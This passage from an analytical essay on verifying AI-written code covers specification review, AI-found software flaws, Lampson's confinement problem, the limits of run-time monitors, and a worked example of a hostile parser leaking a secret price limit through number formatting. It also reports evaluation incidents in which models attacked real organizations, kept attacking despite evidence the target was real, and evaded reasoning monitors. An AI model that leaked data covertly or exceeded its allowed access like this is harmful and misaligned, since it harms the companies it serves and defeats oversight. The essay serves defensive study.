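Someone therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement. The main argument that this is feasible is that they are usually far shorter than the proof, as in AlphaProof Code's work on Signal. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* adds that a second reviewer can recheck a random sample to show how often people and AI agents each miss a mismatch. CryptoProver's design reduces the work further, because people have to approve only the requirements for the public functions and the trusted library.

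But there is evidence that short statements are easy to get wrong. A 2026 audit cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems used to measure how well models write proofs. Some of the statements were true only because nothing could meet their conditions. Having a model review the statements does not yet solve the problem. In studies that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5 percent of the graduate-level mathematical statements an agent wrote in Lean compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. Models that judged specifications for Rust programs missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

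In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, published in September 2026, two practitioners explain a $256 bet they have made with each other. Max, a formal-methods researcher, expects that within a year a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will pass comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. The flaw could be in the statement or in Lean. Thomas, who writes software for Lean's mathematical library, thinks experts will find it sooner because Lean lets them inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. He admits that his argument mainly concerns bugs in Lean rather than wrong statements. Both want people to be as suspicious of new definitions as they are of new axioms.

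People can probably review specifications at this scale, but reading alone is not enough. The reviews of Philipp's translation rules worked because the reviewers had to produce counterexamples. Checks against test vectors and OpenSSH also caught errors that the proofs did not cover. A specification with no outside reference, such as one for a company's internal software, is much harder to check. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable formal specifications, so that many projects could share one carefully reviewed text. Such texts would need testing too. In his later work on solvers, Philipp found a misplaced parenthesis in a definition in the published SMT-LIB standard.

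## What changes when the author may be a hostile model

If a checker is sound, the producer's skill and hostility make no difference. In practice, every widely used checker has had bugs and every policy has permitted some harm. The damage stayed limited partly because few people had the skill and time to find these weaknesses. Capable AI models have made them much easier to find. The models also produce more code than people can read, and they can do harm without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

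### The cost of finding a flaw

The winners of Google's 2009 Native Client contest reported 12 valid flaws. In 2026 a small team could find far more by running a model many times. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic's model had found previously unknown flaws in every major browser and operating system. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and started each copy of the model on a different file. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw.

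Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes 271 security bugs that the same model found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, though it bases these ratings on the type of error and usually doesn't build an exploit. One of the bugs Mozilla has made public allowed an escape from RLBox, the sandbox in which Firefox confines third-party libraries. The mistake was in the code that checks values as they leave the sandbox.

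Later models built complete attacks. In Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), an unreleased model combined flaws into five attacks. One ran the attacker's code in Chrome after a single click, and another ran it on Linux machines with no action by the user. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November, describes a run in which AI agents found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Each flaw lets a program with ordinary rights take full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026).

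People ordered and paid for all these searches. A model sabotaging a program while writing it could hardly spend a million dollars on computing unnoticed, although it could use a flaw it did not have to search for. The figures are therefore a better guide to attacks by a person using a model than to attacks by a model acting alone.

Defenders can run the same searches first, and in a small target they may find every flaw the searches can detect. The Bytecode Alliance reports that when Wasmtime's developers spent three weeks searching their engine with AI tools, they found less after the first week and no new security flaws after the second. Flaws may remain, since OpenAI found that stronger models find more. Still, a proof checker of a few thousand lines gives an attacker much less to search than a browser or a kernel. A WebAssembly module without imports can't call the kernel, so it would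 have to escape the engine before it could use any of the 948 Linux flaws.

### More code, and an author who knows the checker

People cannot review code as fast as a model can write it. When Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests, it had about 481 million transcripts to examine. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Repairs can also become a bottleneck. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, with code from more than 100 people.

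A high volume of submissions also makes a verifier's rare errors matter more. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one harmful program in a million. It would almost certainly reject all of a hundred harmful programs, but an attacker who can submit ten million can expect about ten to pass. A sound verifier accepts no harmful programs, however many are submitted, which is an advantage of proofs over reviewing a sample.

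The designers of earlier systems did not rely on keeping the checker secret, but an attacker needed expertise to break it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. A model's training data may also have included a checker's source code and its past bugs, and Wasmtime's second address-calculation error shows that similar bugs can recur.

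An applet usually had to escape from the sandbox for its author to gain anything, because the user's files were outside it. When a model writes a company's software, the program often doesn't need to escape, because the company gives it data and acts on the results.

### A parser and the confinement problem

Suppose a company asks a model to write a parser for its order spreadsheets. The parser receives the bytes of a file and returns text listing the items, prices and delivery dates on the visible sheet. The company sends this text to a supplier. The file also has a hidden sheet with the highest price the company would pay, which the supplier must not learn.

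*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs a stranger's program, called a service. Even if the customer prevents all unauthorized access, the service can still do harm by failing to "perform as advertised" or by leaking the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

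- **Storage channels** use something the system keeps. The service might write the data to a file or, less obviously, use the system's file locks. If two programs cannot have a file open at once, the service can open it to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, and its owner's program can read the signal by trying to open the file.
- **Legitimate channels** carry information that the owner is supposed to receive. Lampson's example is the bill, whose amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data.
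- **Covert channels** use effects that nobody intended for communication. The service might alternate between heavy and light computation while another program measures how much the machine slows down.

One solution is total isolation, in which the service keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. Lampson thought this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak. A WebAssembly module without imports comes close if the company starts a fresh copy for each file. But the parser's text still reaches the supplier and is a legitimate channel.

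Lampson proposed that the caller determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. The caller could specify every character of the text and always deliver it after the same delay. This can take a lot of resources, so the caller might instead accept a small leak and limit its rate.

### What a monitor can't see in one run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which policies a run-time monitor can enforce. The monitor observes each step of a program and stops it before it violates the policy. Its decisions can depend on what has happened so far in the current run, but not on what the program will do later or would have done with other input.

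Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates the property, it does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. Necula's rule against sending data after reading a file is an example, because a monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. "The parser eventually returns" is not a safety property, because a parser that has not returned yet might still do so. However, "the parser returns within a million steps" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it.

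The rule that the parser must not reveal the price limit is a different kind of policy. Suppose that a hostile parser adds a zero to the price when the limit is above 15. It has to read through the hidden sheet to reach the visible one, so these are two of its runs:

```
run A:  read limit 14   read price 12.5   write "12.5"
run B:  read limit 16   read price 12.5   write "12.50"
```

Both texts give the right price. A harmless parser that always drops final zeros would produce run A, and one that always writes two decimal places would produce run B. A monitor that accepts every run of both harmless parsers must therefore accept the leaking parser too. The leak shows only when someone compares the two runs and sees that the text differs although the visible price is the same.

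In symbols, the policy that a monitor enforces has the form

for every run *r* of the program, *r* is acceptable

while the rule against leaking has the form

for every two runs *r* and *s*, if visible(*r*) = visible(*s*), then text(*r*) = text(*s*)

Software fault isolation has the same limit, although it builds the monitor into the program's own instructions. As Schneider notes, a monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. It could stop any parser that reads the hidden sheet, but this would also stop both harmless ones. If the company had a trusted program that understood the file format, the best solution would be to remove that sheet before calling the parser, but such a program would already include most of a parser.

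### Proofs about two runs

A proof is not restricted to the run in progress. An information-flow certificate shows that secret inputs do not affect public outputs. For the parser, it has to prove that

for all files *f* and *g*, if visible(*f*) = visible(*g*), then parse(*f*) = parse(*g*)

The producer can turn this into an ordinary verification problem by treating two copies of the parser as one program. The precondition is that both copies receive files with the same visible sheet, and the postcondition is that they return the same text. A useful invariant might be that both copies have written the same text so far. The hostile parser breaks this invariant when one copy reads a limit of 14 and the other a limit of 16, so no valid proof exists. The consumer can compute the verification condition from the code and check the proof, as in Necula's system.

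A type checker can do this with less work from the producer. It labels each value as public or secret. Anything the program calculates from a secret is also secret, and so is anything it writes in a branch that depends on one. The checker rejects the hostile parser because the test of the price limit determines which public text the parser writes. Like other type checkers, it also rejects some harmless programs, such as a parser that tests the limit but writes the same text in either case.

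Either kind of certificate covers only the outputs named in its definition. The parser could return the same text in every case but take a second longer when the limit is above 15, and a supplier who could time the response would learn the secret. A definition can include running time, but the proof then needs a model of the processor's timing, and Spectre showed how much such models can leave out.

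Some useful programs must reveal part of a secret. If the company wanted the parser to mark prices above the company's secret limit, it would have to define an exception to the rule that permits the mark and nothing else. Even then, anyone who saw enough marked and unmarked prices could estimate the limit.

### The wrong outputs that remain

Each guarantee rules out some harm by the parser and leaves other wrong outputs possible.

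| Guarantee | What it rules out | A wrong output that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | A very long item name overwrites other data | "21.50" for a price of 12.50 |
| WebAssembly sandbox without imports | The parser opens files, uses the network or changes the host's memory | An item name that the supplier's spreadsheet program treats as a formula |
| Full functional specification | Any text that the specification does not allow | A delivery date one day late, because the specification is wrong |
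| Information-flow proof | Any effect of the hidden sheet on the text | "21.50" for 12.50 on orders from one supplier |

The sandbox does not imply memory safety inside the module. A full functional specification may not prevent the leak either. If it requires only that each number in the text equal the number in the cell, the hostile parser can send a bit by choosing between "12.5" and "12.50". A specification that determines every character from the visible sheet implies the information-flow property, because the text then cannot depend on the hidden sheet.

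The late delivery date comes from a quirk in how Excel stores dates. It numbers the days from 1 January 1900, which is day 1, but includes 29 February 1900, which did not exist. A specification that follows the real calendar therefore makes every date from March 1900 onward one day late. The parser could have a valid proof, and all four guarantees could hold, while every order had the wrong delivery date. This specification is not vacuous, and a reviewer who did not know about the quirk would probably approve it.

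The same example shows why "not sabotaged" has no general formal statement. A model might choose the wrong rule by mistake, or it might know about the quirk and choose that rule on purpose. The two parsers could be identical byte for byte, so no property of their behaviour could distinguish them. Only the author's intention would differ, and the program does not contain it.

The company could instead define sabotage by its effect, as any output it would not have wanted. To prove that there is none, it would need a complete and correct formal specification of what it wants, including in cases it has not thought of, and it does not have one.

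Some forms of sabotage can be formally defined. For example, the company could require that changing only the supplier's name never changes a price in the text. This check, which again compares two runs, would rule out a parser that swaps digits for one supplier. The company cannot require that the text stay the same when the price changes, because the text is supposed to depend on the price. A parser that changed only prices ending in .37 would pass the supplier check, and the company would need a specification of the correct price to expose it.

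Lampson noted that when a program performs badly, its wrong outputs at least give the customer evidence for a claim, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. This helps less against a model that can choose to make only rare errors. If the parser changes one price in 10,000, the company may not notice, or may take the mistake for a typing error.

### A boundary left open

Even a guarantee as simple as blocking a program's network access depends on someone setting up the boundary correctly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected to the internet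 without either company knowing.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found three incidents involving real organizations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public collection from which most Python users install software. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
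- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The models used weak passwords, an exposed debugging page and a package service open to anyone with an account, so they did not need to defeat a sandbox. In a separate incident that month, OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown flaw. A better verifier might have helped prevent that escape, but it would not have helped against the use of a connection that was already open.

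In July Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour. By September, after finding a fourth incident that its first search had missed, it had changed its assessment. The models had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real, and Mythos 5 often kept attacking when researchers edited the record to make this clearer. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide anything. The incidents therefore show that an open connection can lead to serious harm even without a deliberately hostile model, but not how such a model would behave.

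Anthropic also tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Closing the network connection would have stopped the upload regardless of the model's reasoning.

The parser's sandbox could fail in a similar way. If an engineer later added an import that sends error messages to an outside logging service, the module would still pass validation, but a hostile parser could leak the price limit in an error message. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs during them, would have helped. The company using the parser could do the same by running a harmless module that tries every import and confirming that no data leaves the machine.

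Some programs need a network connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there. For programs like these, someone has to decide which uses of the connection to allow, and the policy is again only as good as that decision.

### Less to review, or a false sense of safety

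Partial certificates are still useful because they reduce what people have to review. If the parser runs without imports, reviewers don't need to search its code for hidden network connections. If it also has an information-flow proof, they don't need to examine the text for signals about the price limit. They can concentrate on whether the items, prices and dates are right, which test files can help them check. A certificate against leaks is especially valuable because, as Lampson observed, a leak usually leaves no evidence.

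Guarantees can also be combined. Schneider points out that when several monitors run on the same program, together they enforce all their policies. A company can therefore start with a simple rule and add others later. Mozilla has evidence that such layers work against capable models. Researchers had escaped from Firefox's sandbox by altering shared objects in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla then made those objects unchangeable by default, and its logs show that the AI models tried this route many times and failed.

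People may mistake a partial certificate for a complete one. Carlini and colleagues report a memory-corruption flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared computer. The monitor's developers had used a memory-safe language, but such languages let programmers bypass the safety rules where software has to work directly with the hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working escape, but the label "memory-safe" was wrong for the code that contained it. Similarly, the published proofs for Wasmtime's compiler did not cover a later change.

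These cases show that a guarantee can cover less than its name suggests. It would take an experiment to establish whether reviewers become careless when they see a certificate, but the risk is real enough that a certificate should list what it leaves out, as Philipp's manifest does for his solver checkers. The company would learn very little from the label "Verified" on the parser, but from "Cannot use the network; prices and dates not checked" its staff would know to compare the parser's prices and dates with those that Excel displays.
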